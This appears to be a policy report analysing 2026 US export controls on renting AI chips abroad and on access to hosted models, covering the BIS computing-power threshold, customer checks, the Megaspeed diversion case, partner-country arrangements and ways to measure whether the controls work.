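A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. National Law Review (2026) calculates that 758 H100s exceed the threshold, with a total TPP of 12,000,656. With Nvidia's newer B300, 223 chips are enough.

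BIS also adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as a single system. The link can be digital or physical.

| H100s provided to covered companies | Aggregate TPP | License under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| 757 at one site | 11,984,824 | No |
| 758 at one site | 12,000,656 | Yes |
| 400 at each of two linked sites | 12,665,600 | Yes |
| 400 at each of two unlinked sites | 6,332,800 per site | No |
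| 100 for each of eight covered companies at one site | 12,665,600 | Yes, if BIS adds the companies together |
| 700 at each of ten unlinked sites, all for one company | 11,082,400 per site | No |

The table's last two rows have an odd result. WilmerHale's description of BIS as counting what covered companies receive at a data center suggests that eight small startups could trigger the requirement together. Yet one large company could rent 7,000 chips at ten unlinked sites without triggering it. It couldn't easily use them all for a single training run, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly across sites. But it could use them to answer its customers' questions, since each site can run its own copy of a model. BIS can respond to such an arrangement with an is-informed letter. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) already advises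 operators with several sites to assess whether the sites count as linked and whether to separate the chips that serve covered customers from the rest.

The threshold is low by earlier standards. National Law Review compares it with the 26,900,000 TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer per year without a license. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. If an H100 draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 758 of them need about 1.1 megawatts.

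Even so, a company can use distillation while staying below the threshold. The rule does make it hard to build a frontier model from scratch at one site, because training with 10²⁶ operations on 757 chips would take more than four years, assuming each chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second. Distillation takes much less computing power. Suppose a laboratory used the nearly 29 million exchanges that Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting, at 1,000 tokens each, to train an existing model with 100 billion weights. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, this would take about 1.7 × 10²² operations, which a hundred chips could finish in two days. If the exchanges were ten times as long, the training would take 20 days. The provider therefore still has to prevent distillation by protecting its model's answers, because a limit on rented chips applies only after the answers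 have been collected and is too high to stop the training.

### Finding out who uses the chips

A supplier needs a license under section 744.24 only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of that use, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement simply by not asking. According to National Law Review, the rule requires a supplier that wants to show it lacked knowledge to get information about the data center's own KYC checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls the data center's customers.

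If the data center won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives the supplier a reason to insist on answers, and a data center that wants chips a reason to give them. But the data center may have promised its customers confidentiality. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they now need.

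The data center operator has to ask about a wider group of companies than the license requirement names. Suppose a startup is headquartered and managed in Singapore, and a Chinese investor owns 30% of it. Renting to the startup shouldn't require a license, because it has no ultimate parent in China, but the operator still has to find out about the investor. BIS added the ownership question to catch restructurings and spinoffs. Lawyers differ on how far it changes the license requirement. Jones Day describes the requirement as covering any entity that people or companies in D:5 countries own or control, while WilmerHale refers only to headquarters. A cautious supplier would follow Jones Day's reading and turn away some customers that the rule may not cover.

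When a shipment needs no license, the supplier must still tell the operator receiving it that a later change to a restricted use would require one. This notice prevents operators from claiming ignorance. It doesn't help the supplier detect a lie, so the control still depends on the honesty of a foreign operator that earns money from renting out the computing power.

### Models for someone else's use

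The rule "looks through the direct customer", according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Holland & Knight quotes an example from the preamble in which a data center's customer is outside the D:5 group but is training models for a D:5 company or "providing SI models" to one.

Suppose a Singapore software firm with no Chinese owners rents 1,000 H100s in Warsaw and trains a model for a retailer in Shanghai. The rental may need a license because the firm is acting for the retailer. The data center operator's contract is with the Singapore firm, so the operator might never learn about the retailer unless it asks.

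The rule's effect is less clear if the firm keeps the model and sells the retailer hosted access. "Providing" a model could mean handing over a copy or merely answering prompts. If it includes answering prompts, the rule also controls hosted access, at least when the servers are abroad. BIS would then have to decide how much computing power to count. If the firm used 5,000 H100s and covered companies sent 10% of the requests, their share would be 500 chips, or 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. Counting all 5,000 would give 79 million. A firm that serves every customer from the same chips can calculate the share only by measuring each customer's use and knowing who owns that customer.

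### The deadline for existing rentals

Some data centers were already providing more than the threshold to covered companies when the rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Under the new section 744.24(b)(3), they have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. The rule requires them to "obtain" a license in that time, so an operator whose application is still pending on February 17 would apparently miss the deadline.

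An operator that misses it will "face future export restrictions", as Morrison Foerster quotes the rule. The penalty seems to be losing access to future chips more than a fine for the rental itself. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition in the EAR the existing rentals would violate. That may matter little to an operator that plans to buy Nvidia's next chips, since losing them could ruin its business, but an operator that already has all the chips it wants has less to fear from such restrictions.

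Lenders have begun to enforce the rule before the deadline. The Insider's *Крупные банки начали проверять дата-центры в Юго-Восточной Азии из-за новых ограничений США*, citing Bloomberg, reported that Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's three largest banks had asked data center clients to say who uses their chips and prove that they comply. Lenders also froze work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance. A bank can refuse a loan before anyone buys the chips, and it may check more carefully than an operator that wants the rent, because its own money is at risk if BIS cuts off the borrower.

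### Chips for five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. A bank in Jakarta that wanted 50 H100s for its own fraud detection would therefore need a licensed supplier, even though it doesn't rent computing power to anyone.

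The requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier reports the transaction to BIS. According to National Law Review, these monthly reports list the parties, their ultimate parents, and the destination, product, quantity and computing power. Amazon could thus equip a data center in Malaysia without this license, but it would still need a license under section 744.24 to rent 758 of the H100s there to ByteDance.

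This exclusion favors American cloud companies over local ones. BIS may reasonably expect to supervise Amazon more easily than an unfamiliar operator in Johor, but a Malaysian company with careful checks might wait months for chips that its American competitor gets at once. When BIS reviews an application, it considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well the country coordinates with BIS, so the Malaysian company's chances depend partly on its government.

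Holland & Knight's account of the rule also lists a license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. BIS's summary lists only the five countries. The firm may include the Emirates because the rule also restored older requirements for several groups of countries.

The five-country requirement is easier to avoid by switching countries than Section 744.24. A supplier could avoid the five-country requirement by shipping to a neighboring country that is not on the list, until Commerce added that country. Section 744.24 applies to foreign data centers everywhere, so moving the chips does not avoid it if the customer stays the same and the operator reports honestly.

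### Were the rentals already unlawful?

BIS says the law already prohibited some rentals. Since October 2023, section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR has required a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. According to the new rule's preamble, the requirement has always covered chips for a data center where such an entity is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50% of the total computing power. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to disclose the violation themselves.

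The older control depends on a customer's share of the data center and the new one on the amount of computing power, so a rental can fall under one, both or neither.

| H100s in the data center | H100s rented to one Chinese company | Older control, as BIS reads it | New control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 (40%; 6.3 million TPP) | No license | No license |
| 1,000 | 600 (60%; 9.5 million TPP) | License | No license |
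| 10,000 | 2,000 (20%; 31.7 million TPP) | No license | License |
| 10,000 | 6,000 (60%; 95.0 million TPP) | License | License |

BIS has a fair argument from the regulation's wording. When someone ships 1,000 chips to Malaysia because a company in Beijing has agreed to rent nearly all of them, they are in an ordinary sense shipping the chips for that company. BIS's 2009 opinion doesn't contradict this, because it concerned providing computing power as a service, while section 744.23 concerns shipping the chips.

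But companies had good reason to read the control more narrowly. National Law Review notes that in the 2023 rule BIS did not expressly state that "for an entity" included supplying computing power as a service. Companies built data centers across Southeast Asia on the understanding that they could rent to Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". BIS describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". This description is consistent with BIS's position if the extension concerns only customers below 50%, but a company could reasonably ask why BIS didn't publish the 50% figure when it wrote the rule.

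The dispute puts operators in a difficult position before February. Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 60% of its chips to a Chinese company. If it applies for a license to continue, it reveals a rental that BIS may consider a violation since the day the chips arrived, but if it says nothing, it risks losing future supplies. BIS could get more honest applications by promising not to penalize past rentals that operators disclose by the deadline.

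### BIS's authority and the gap in the United States

BIS may be regulating a service, which weakens its legal position. Its authority over chip shipments is well established. Its argument is less secure when an operator signs up a new customer for chips it already owns, because BIS has to treat the change of customer as a transfer of the chips. The argument is weakest for rentals that began before November 19 and haven't changed, since nobody has exported or transferred anything.

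The Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had argued for, would remove much of this doubt. According to WilmerHale, it had some support from both parties but had not become law by November 18, 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The rule's authorship is also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, but companies have to comply in the meantime.

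The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported and, as National Law Review adds, the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country. A company in Shanghai could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a license under section 744.24, while a provider in Warsaw would need one to rent 758 to the same company.

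One reason to treat the Warsaw and Virginia operators differently is that American authorities can subpoena the one in Virginia, inspect its building and order it to stop the rental without asking another government. But they first have to learn who the customer is, and Commerce doesn't seem to have finished the 2024 proposal that would have made American operators verify foreign customers. The Warsaw operator must look into who owns its customers if it wants more chips, but the Virginia operator has no matching duty under this rule, so the United States could be the weakest jurisdiction for large rentals.

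The rule also fits awkwardly with US policy on selling chips. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the review of certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case decisions. President Trump also approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100. A Chinese company might get permission to buy chips that a data center operator in Malaysia needs permission to rent to it. Renting gives the United States more control, because an operator can end a rental but exported chips can't be recalled. BIS would give up that control if it approved purchases more readily than rentals.

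### Evidence of diversion

Smuggling gets around the rule altogether, and it is hard to measure, partly because lawful trade looks similar. National Law Review observes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as the controls on China tightened. A chip that stays in Johor and serves a Chinese customer remotely counts as a Malaysian import, and so does one that a smuggler later sends to Shenzhen. Import figures therefore give only an upper limit on diversion through a country. Chinese companies had less reason to smuggle while renting appeared to be legal, so more of them may try it if the new rule works.

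Megaspeed, a data center company based in Singapore, grew within three years from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company into one of Asia's largest buyers of American chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia's China loophole*, which relies on CNN. Singapore corporate records cited by the Associated Press show that its assets rose roughly 90-fold from late 2023 to 2024, to almost $3 billion. Its revenue went from nothing in 2023 to more than $294 million in 2024. This growth doesn't establish smuggling, because a lawful company that rented chips to Chinese customers could have grown just as fast.

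Megaspeed is accused of helping Chinese customers obtain chips that US law barred them from buying. Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* (2026) says the New York Times reported in October 2025 that the US was investigating the matter. Megaspeed denies sending restricted chips to China and says it takes export law "extremely seriously". Singapore has also been investigating. Its home affairs ministry said it had seized a former Megaspeed executive's passport in 2025 during an inquiry into other possible offenses, including the purchase of servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. The ministry also said it lacked enough evidence on at least one point.

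The case became a scandal in November 2026, when newspapers reported that the same executive had had an affair with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and that US intelligence agencies suspected her of working for Beijing. Huang resigned on November 12, and The Insider reports that Nvidia later reinstated him. The Associated Press could not confirm the reports. As of Huang's resignation, the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about the spying allegation, which China denies. CNN reported that officials disagreed about the strength of the evidence. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets.

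The Information reported the largest figure in the case, saying that the relationship facilitated at least $7.5 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would be 250,000 chips. Head Topics repeats the figure without explaining how it was calculated. "Sales to China" might include chips that stayed in Southeast Asia for Chinese customers to use remotely, so using the figure to estimate smuggling could count rentals as diversion.

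Commerce put Megaspeed and its subsidiaries on the Entity List on November 23, according to Freedom Bunker's *Toxic Tenant* (2026), a secondhand account that draws on Bloomberg. *Toxic Tenant* also reports a criminal investigation by the Justice Department, and quotes Commerce as citing "the significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. A listing on this ground requires a judgment about risk, a much lower standard than that for a criminal conviction.

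The listing reportedly led DayOne, a Singapore data center company, to tell its lenders right away that it would end its contracts with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit within 90 days. That unit rented 18 megawatts, enough for about 12,000 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each, or nearly 16 times the threshold in section 744.24. DayOne hoped to sell shares in the United States, which gave it another reason to act quickly. But eviction alone doesn't cut off access to the chips. If the tenant owns them, it has to move them, and investigators may find chips harder to track in transit than in a known building.

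Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Comparing the serial numbers of the chips Nvidia sold with those in the racks would be the most direct test of the smuggling accusation, since someone would have to account for any missing chips. Because Megaspeed is paying for the census, the results would be more convincing if BIS could choose some of the sites and inspect them itself. Even after a complete count, investigators would need Megaspeed's customer records and the names of those customers' owners to find out who had used the chips remotely.

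## Setting terms for partner jurisdictions

BIS can cut a foreign data center off from future chips, but it can't search a building in Johor or demand a Malaysian company's customer records without Malaysia's help. The United States therefore has to decide how much access each third country should get and what to ask for in return.

### Four choices

| Choice | What it asks of the partner's law | Who inspects | What it asks of companies | Example |
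|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional access | Nothing new | Nobody beyond the provider and its intermediaries | Accept the ordinary terms of sale | Fable 5 in most countries since July 2026 |
| Access for named organizations | Little | The controlling government vets each applicant | Apply, and show that they can comply | Advanced chips in the UAE |
| Access in return for security duties | Power to demand records and punish false ones | The partner's officials, the controlling government's, or an auditor | Secure their buildings, keep records and identify customers | The agreement between Microsoft and G42 |
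| Refusal | Nothing, except perhaps help against smuggling | Customs and police | Do without, or find a substitute | Mythos 5 outside the United States in July 2026 |

A government can combine these choices, as the United States did with the UAE. Naming organizations requires little work from the partner's government but is practical only when there are few of them. If BIS spent 20 hours on each application, vetting 5,000 companies would take about 50 people a full year. Security requirements can cover a whole industry, but the partner then needs laws and inspectors to enforce them.

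The American AI Exports Program leaves sellers to set most of the terms. President Trump's executive order of July 2025 invited groups of companies to propose packages of American chips, models and applications for particular countries. Each proposal must include measures to secure the models and must comply with US export controls. The order sets no security standard and gives the partner country's inspectors no role.

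### Named companies in the UAE

The UAE's arrangement began in April 2024, when Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Microsoft (2024) said the two companies had signed a binding Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is between the companies, which consulted the US and UAE governments. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says the agreement covers cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. The document doesn't say who inspects G42 or what G42 would lose by breaking the agreement. Microsoft could presumably withdraw its services, but that would damage its own investment in G42.

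The US rule on chips for the UAE is more specific. It was published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) and took effect on July 10, 2026. BIS moved the UAE into a country group with easier terms but still requires a license for advanced chips, except for named recipients: the UAE's government agencies, eight American companies and their subsidiaries, G42, and a related company, Core42. The government's exemption doesn't cover state-owned corporations or government contractors.

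Any other company in the UAE can ask BIS to add it to the list. The Commerce Secretary consults the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, considers the company's record and ability to comply, and decides within 30 days. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls the process "undefined", so an applicant may not know what evidence will satisfy BIS.

The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027. To keep them, the companies must become American companies or apply again, and the rule doesn't specify what becoming American would require. The deadline helps BIS, which can let an approval lapse without proving a breach. But a lapse would stop only new deliveries, not the use of chips already in Abu Dhabi.

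BIS has an export control officer in the UAE. G42 is also testing a system, the Common Operating Picture, which the UAE Embassy says tracks every workload on G42's American chips and lets US partners see in real time who is using them. The embassy quotes an American official who calls the system voluntary, so G42 could presumably turn it off. Even if it works as described, such a system can show only which account used a chip, and someone still has to find out who owns the company behind the account.

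These chips also run hosted models. In 2025 Microsoft had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE and used them to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to *Microsoft’s $15.2B UAE investment turns Gulf State into test case*. That is about 107 million TPP by the EAR's measure. The UAE rule doesn't override the EAR's restrictions on particular uses, so Microsoft would still need a license to provide more than about 11% of this capacity to Chinese companies. Some model weights are presumably in the UAE too. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025) reported that Microsoft had to meet cybersecurity and physical security requirements to get its chip license. The same precautions would make the weights harder to steal.

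Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* explains that the approvals depend on the UAE's commitment to match its domestic AI investments with investments in the United States, a term that has little to do with security. A poorer country couldn't make that commitment, even if it had better inspectors. General political agreements seem to matter less. Singapore, like the UAE, has signed the State Department's Pax Silica declaration on economic security, but it still became one of the five countries that need licenses for advanced chips.

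### Malaysia's permits and disclosures

In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said Washington wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). Malaysia now requires a permit to export advanced AI chips under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which the trade ministry administers (WTO, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*, 2026). When the ministry announced the permit, it threatened violators with legal action and warned companies that they could also face foreign sanctions (The Exchange Asia, *Malaysia Mandates Strategic Trade Permit for US-Origin AI Chip Exports*).

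The permit helps against smuggling but not against remote use, because a company in Shanghai that rents chips in Johor doesn't export anything. Malaysia plans another law that would require data centers to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported chips and re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*. He offered to confirm information for US authorities if they asked. He didn't say whether operators would have to report serial numbers or whether anyone would inspect the sites.

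Measuring a data center's electricity use is a poor substitute for inspecting its chips. Suppose a data center reports 6,000 chips that draw 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, for a total of 9 megawatts. If someone removed 1,000 chips and ran the other 5,000 harder, at 1.8 kilowatts each, the total would stay the same. An inspector who compared serial numbers would notice the missing chips.

Malaysia also knows little about who uses the chips. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that in late November, Johari said operators had not yet given his ministry details about their customers in China. An analyst quoted there said that operators had never had to disclose this and that most are bound by confidentiality agreements. A company that only rents out space and power may not know who uses its tenant's machines. The ministry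 plans to collect the information under the new requirements, but according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, the bill is not expected to reach Parliament until 2027. American suppliers and Malaysian operators will probably have to meet BIS's February deadline without that information.

Malaysia has good reasons both to cooperate and to avoid looking too closely. Data centers made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. On November 12, Johari said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Twelve days later, after the United States had reportedly put Megaspeed and its subsidiaries on the Entity List, he said agencies were verifying the company's position, and he referred questions about a police investigation to another minister. American pressure may have changed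 the government's mind, although the police may have been acting independently. The Vanguard USA reports that Commerce has also threatened import restrictions and Entity List designations against countries that tolerate evasion.

Suppliers can set terms where the host country has none. The Vanguard USA, citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of new business. That limit would satisfy BIS's older control, which applies above 50% of a data center's computing power, but not the new one, since 49% of a site with 10,000 H100s is more than six times the new threshold.

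### Singapore's fraud cases

Singapore doesn't enforce American export controls, but it prosecutes fraud. In its main case over Nvidia chips, prosecutors accuse three executives of the Aperia group of telling Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the final user of servers, when the servers went to others. Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026) dates the alleged false statements from November 2023 to February 2025. The lawyer for Aperia's chief executive disputes the charges.

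Singapore has also charged alleged buyers. *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) reports that Shi Bingzhe became the fifth defendant on November 12, 2026. He was a director of one company and the chief operating officer of another, and the two companies bought 917 servers from Aperia. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* puts the servers' value at more than $100 million. The police say the companies had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of fraud. Shi's lawyer says Shi is cooperating.

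The penalties are much heavier than those in a provider's contract. Under Anthropic's terms, a customer that broke the rules would usually owe at most a year's fees. Shi could receive up to ten years in prison on each of 41 charges. His companies could each be fined S$1 million per charge, or twice the value of the criminal proceeds if that is more. If a reseller made a 10% profit on $100 million of servers, a $200 million fine would make the trade unprofitable on average if the chance of conviction were above about 5%.

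But fraud law applies only if somebody lied. If Aperia had told Dell the truth and Dell had sold the servers anyway, Singapore would have had no fraud to prosecute. The same limit would apply to hosted models. A subsidiary that hid its Chinese owner from Anthropic might be committing fraud, but the Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent subsidiaries that bought from OpenAI and Google reportedly did so with the providers' knowledge.

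Prosecution is also slow. The case returns to court in January 2027, more than three years after the first alleged lie. Singapore's home affairs minister said in March 2025 that he didn't know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia or gone on to another country.

### Allies and Mythos 5

Being a close US ally does not guarantee a country access to the most dangerous models. According to Mondaq, Anthropic first offered a Mythos model in April 2026 to a few dozen cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and the US government. After the June letters, Mythos 5 went only to approved organizations, which National Law Review described in July as US institutions. A French engineer at an approved American power company could therefore use Mythos 5, while France's cyber defense agency apparently could not.

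An ally that wanted access would have had trouble finding out how to qualify. National Law Review notes that nothing about the June restrictions appeared in the Federal Register, whereas a company in Dubai that wants chips can read the UAE rule. OpenAI reportedly also gave the US government the right to approve certain customers, so an ally might have needed Washington's consent for OpenAI's models too.

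Hosted access for an allied agency should in principle need fewer inspectors than a shipment of chips. The provider could admit only named staff from listed internet addresses, as OpenAI does for one of its cyber models, and end access within minutes if something went wrong. Deciding who keeps the records is harder. An agency that used Mythos 5 to search its own networks for weaknesses would reveal those weaknesses in its prompts. It might reasonably refuse to let an American company store them, but without records the provider would find misuse harder to detect. A system like Anthropic's, which lets customers keep the monitoring data, could help if the agency agreed to show the data to an auditor both sides trusted.

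| Case | Who inspects | What happens on breach | What the published terms leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | BIS and its officer in the UAE; US partners can see chip use in G42's pilot | BIS can remove an approval or let it lapse | Penalties under the Microsoft–G42 agreement; standards for new applicants |
| Malaysia | Trade ministry for permits; site inspections not announced | Legal action under the Strategic Trade Act | Whether operators must report serial numbers |
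| Singapore | Police, after a complaint or tip | Prison and fines, if a court finds fraud or money laundering | What happens to remote use that involves no lie |
| Mythos 5 | Commerce approves the organizations; Anthropic runs the service | Anthropic can end access | How a foreign agency could qualify |

### A supplier with a switch

President Macron complained at the G7 summit that the United States can turn a model off "from one day to the next". In its June order, Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq, and customers around the world lost Fable 5 for 19 days. If a hospital in Lyon had built its record system on the model, it would have had no part in the dispute and no way to appeal.

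The obvious alternative is a Chinese open-weight model, which nobody can switch off once a user has a copy. National Law Review has collected several measures of how widely people use these models.

| Measure in mid-2026 | Figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models' share of text processed through OpenRouter | About 61% | Leaves out customers who buy directly or through large cloud platforms |
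| Downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models | More than 1 billion | One user may download a model many times |
| New derivative models on Hugging Face built on Qwen | About 40% | Counts a student's experiment the same as a bank's system |
| Growth in downloads of DeepSeek models since January 2025 | Nearly 1,000% | Doesn't show how many people still use them |

The figures show that many developers already find Chinese models good enough, but they probably don't show that most of the world's businesses do. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and often care about price, so they are the most likely to try a cheaper one. A model some months behind is a poorer substitute for a partner that wants Mythos 5 to defend its networks than for a company that wants to summarize documents.

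Few partners can build a frontier model themselves. According to the same article, about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI is under American or Chinese control. It also cites Stanford's AI Index, which counts 59 notable models from American organizations in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and no more than eight from any other country. Some national projects therefore start from a foreign model. Singapore's SEA-LION moved to a base from Alibaba's Qwen, as did the UAE's K2 Think, although the UAE's ambassador says that his country is "all in on American tech" and isn't hedging. Building on open weights creates a weaker dependence than hosted access does, because Alibaba can't take back the version Singapore already has, though it can decline to publish the next one.

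Most users would do better to keep an open model in reserve than to give up American ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Fable 5 is worth $1 million a year more to a company than an open model, and that a sudden shutdown would cost the company $3 million. Fable 5 is still the better choice unless the annual chance of a shutdown exceeds one in three. A standby system that cost $200,000 a year and reduced the damage from a shutdown to $500,000 would be worth buying if that chance were above 8%. Once many companies have standby systems, the threat of a shutdown gives Washington less influence over their governments.

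Malaysia differs because it wants customers from both sides. Its previous trade minister called its approach to AI chips neutral, according to Bernama's *Malaysia Practises Neutral, Inclusive Approach To AI Chip Access*. If Washington required Malaysia to exclude every Chinese customer, Malaysia would lose business now in return for chip shipments that Washington could later stop with an unpublished letter.

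### What a careless partner can let through

The US government could reply that promising permanent, unconditional access would remove its best remedy against a careless partner. If every partner could buy chips without conditions, smugglers would buy them in whichever country checked least. This argument is strong when applied to chips and copies of model weights, because whoever controls the building where they are kept can give a barred user access or allow a machine to be removed.

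It is much weaker for hosted models. Anthropic can apply the same ownership test in Jakarta as in Paris, and a careless official there can't approve a customer on its behalf. A host country can still weaken the test by registering shell companies without asking who owns them, but the provider can ask those companies for better evidence without punishing everyone else in the country.

The United States could therefore promise partners more for hosted models than for chips. For example, it could publish its grounds for suspending access and give 30 days' notice except in an emergency, which would usually give the hospital in Lyon time to move to another model. The United States could also suspend particular organizations before a whole country. This wouldn't fully satisfy Macron, since Washington would decide what counts as an emergency. For chips, the UAE's list of approved recipients makes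 more sense than unconditional access, especially if BIS also counted serial numbers regularly and published what it expects from applicants.

### How far the spyware comparison goes

The Atlantic Council bases its comparison on its Mythical Beasts project, which mapped the spyware market from 1992 to 2024. The project found that vendors moved across borders, that foreign investment made their owners hard to trace, and that founders and staff often reappeared at new companies after the old ones attracted attention. Controls that named particular companies and countries couldn't keep up with these changes.

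The comparison fits the buyers and middlemen of hosted models well. A Chinese company can use a subsidiary in Singapore, and a relay operator whose accounts are closed can start again under another name. The comparison also fits rented computing power, since Megaspeed grew out of a Chinese gaming company's inactive subsidiary.

But a spyware company that moves takes its product with it. QuaDream's foreign subsidiary could sell spyware because the company had the code and the people who understood it. Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore has no copy of GPT or Claude, and every answer it receives comes from a server that an American provider or its cloud platform controls. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models from every country in response to one letter. This required no international agreement, and no government could have withdrawn spyware the same way.

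Chinese laboratories' subsidiaries outside US jurisdiction still have to buy access from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so a rule that made all three check their customers' ultimate parents would work wherever a subsidiary was registered. The Atlantic Council therefore goes too far when it says that restrictions binding only these companies "accomplish little" if Chinese laboratories can use such subsidiaries. The companies would still have difficulty recognizing hidden owners and borrowed accounts. The warning is more accurate once a laboratory has distilled a model from the providers' answers, because it can then run the result anywhere, much as a spyware company can run its own code.

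The council recommends expanding the BIS affiliates rule, which is currently suspended and would cover hosted access only if such access counts as an export. Requiring providers to check ownership would be more direct. The council's proposal to track people as well as companies looks more promising. In the Singapore case, the same man allegedly helped run both companies that bought the servers, so a seller that compared the managers' names could have noticed the connection.

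## Measuring whether the controls work

A rise in account closures could mean better detection or more abuse. Suppose Anthropic closed 10,000 reseller accounts in one quarter, half of the 20,000 that resellers opened, and closed 20,000 in the next. If resellers opened 25,000 accounts in the second quarter, Anthropic caught 80% of them and missed 5,000. If they opened 80,000, Anthropic caught 25% and missed 60,000.

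Findley and colleagues criticize a similar habit in the policing of financial crime. Governments count successful prosecutions or the dirty money they seize, which gives little idea of how many violations go undetected. Fines have the same weakness. According to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026), the Commerce Secretary told a House subcommittee in April that new BIS agents would pay for themselves through fines. That may be a fair argument for hiring them, but fines are a poor measure of compliance because BIS would collect none if every exporter obeyed the law.

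### Five measures and their biases

| Measure | Definition | Change if controls improve | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price ratio | What a barred user pays for genuine use of a model, divided by the official price | Rises | Stolen cards and sales of logs keep the price low |
| Replacement time | Median time between the closing of a relay's account and the relay's return through another | Rises | Spare accounts hide the cost of each closure |
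| Barred volume | Share of a model's total use that reaches barred users | Falls | Misses the users who hide best |
| Refusal rate | Share of test purchases by barred customers that sellers refuse | Rises | Silence can look like refusal |
| Audit coverage | Share of intermediaries that someone has audited in the past year | Rises | Measures effort and leaves out relays |

Relays that charge a tenth of the official price have a price ratio of 0.10, or 0.20 if only half their answers come from the real model. The ratio is more useful when combined with the volume of use. If a provider's new checks made accounts scarce, the price should rise and use should fall. If both fell, buyers had probably moved to something else, such as a Chinese model, and the checks might not have caused the drop in use. A lower price with more use would suggest that accounts had become easier to get.

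To measure replacement time, a provider could buy access from several relays, close the accounts that deliver its test requests, and time how long each relay takes to restore service. Suppose three relays restore service after two, three and five hours, and two never do. The median is five hours if the provider counts all five relays, but three hours if it drops the two that never do. An operator with 500 accounts in reserve would restore service almost at once, even though it loses an account with each closure, so the provider should also track the price of replacement accounts.

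Barred volume is the closest of the five measures to what the controls are for, but it is the hardest to estimate. A provider could draw 1,000 accounts at random, with each account's chance of selection proportional to its use, and investigate each one thoroughly. If 12 belonged to barred users, the estimate would be that barred users account for about 1.2% of use, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 2.1%. The true figure would probably be higher, because some nominees would pass even a thorough investigation. The sample has to be random because investigating only flagged accounts would not find the barred users whom the provider's detection misses.

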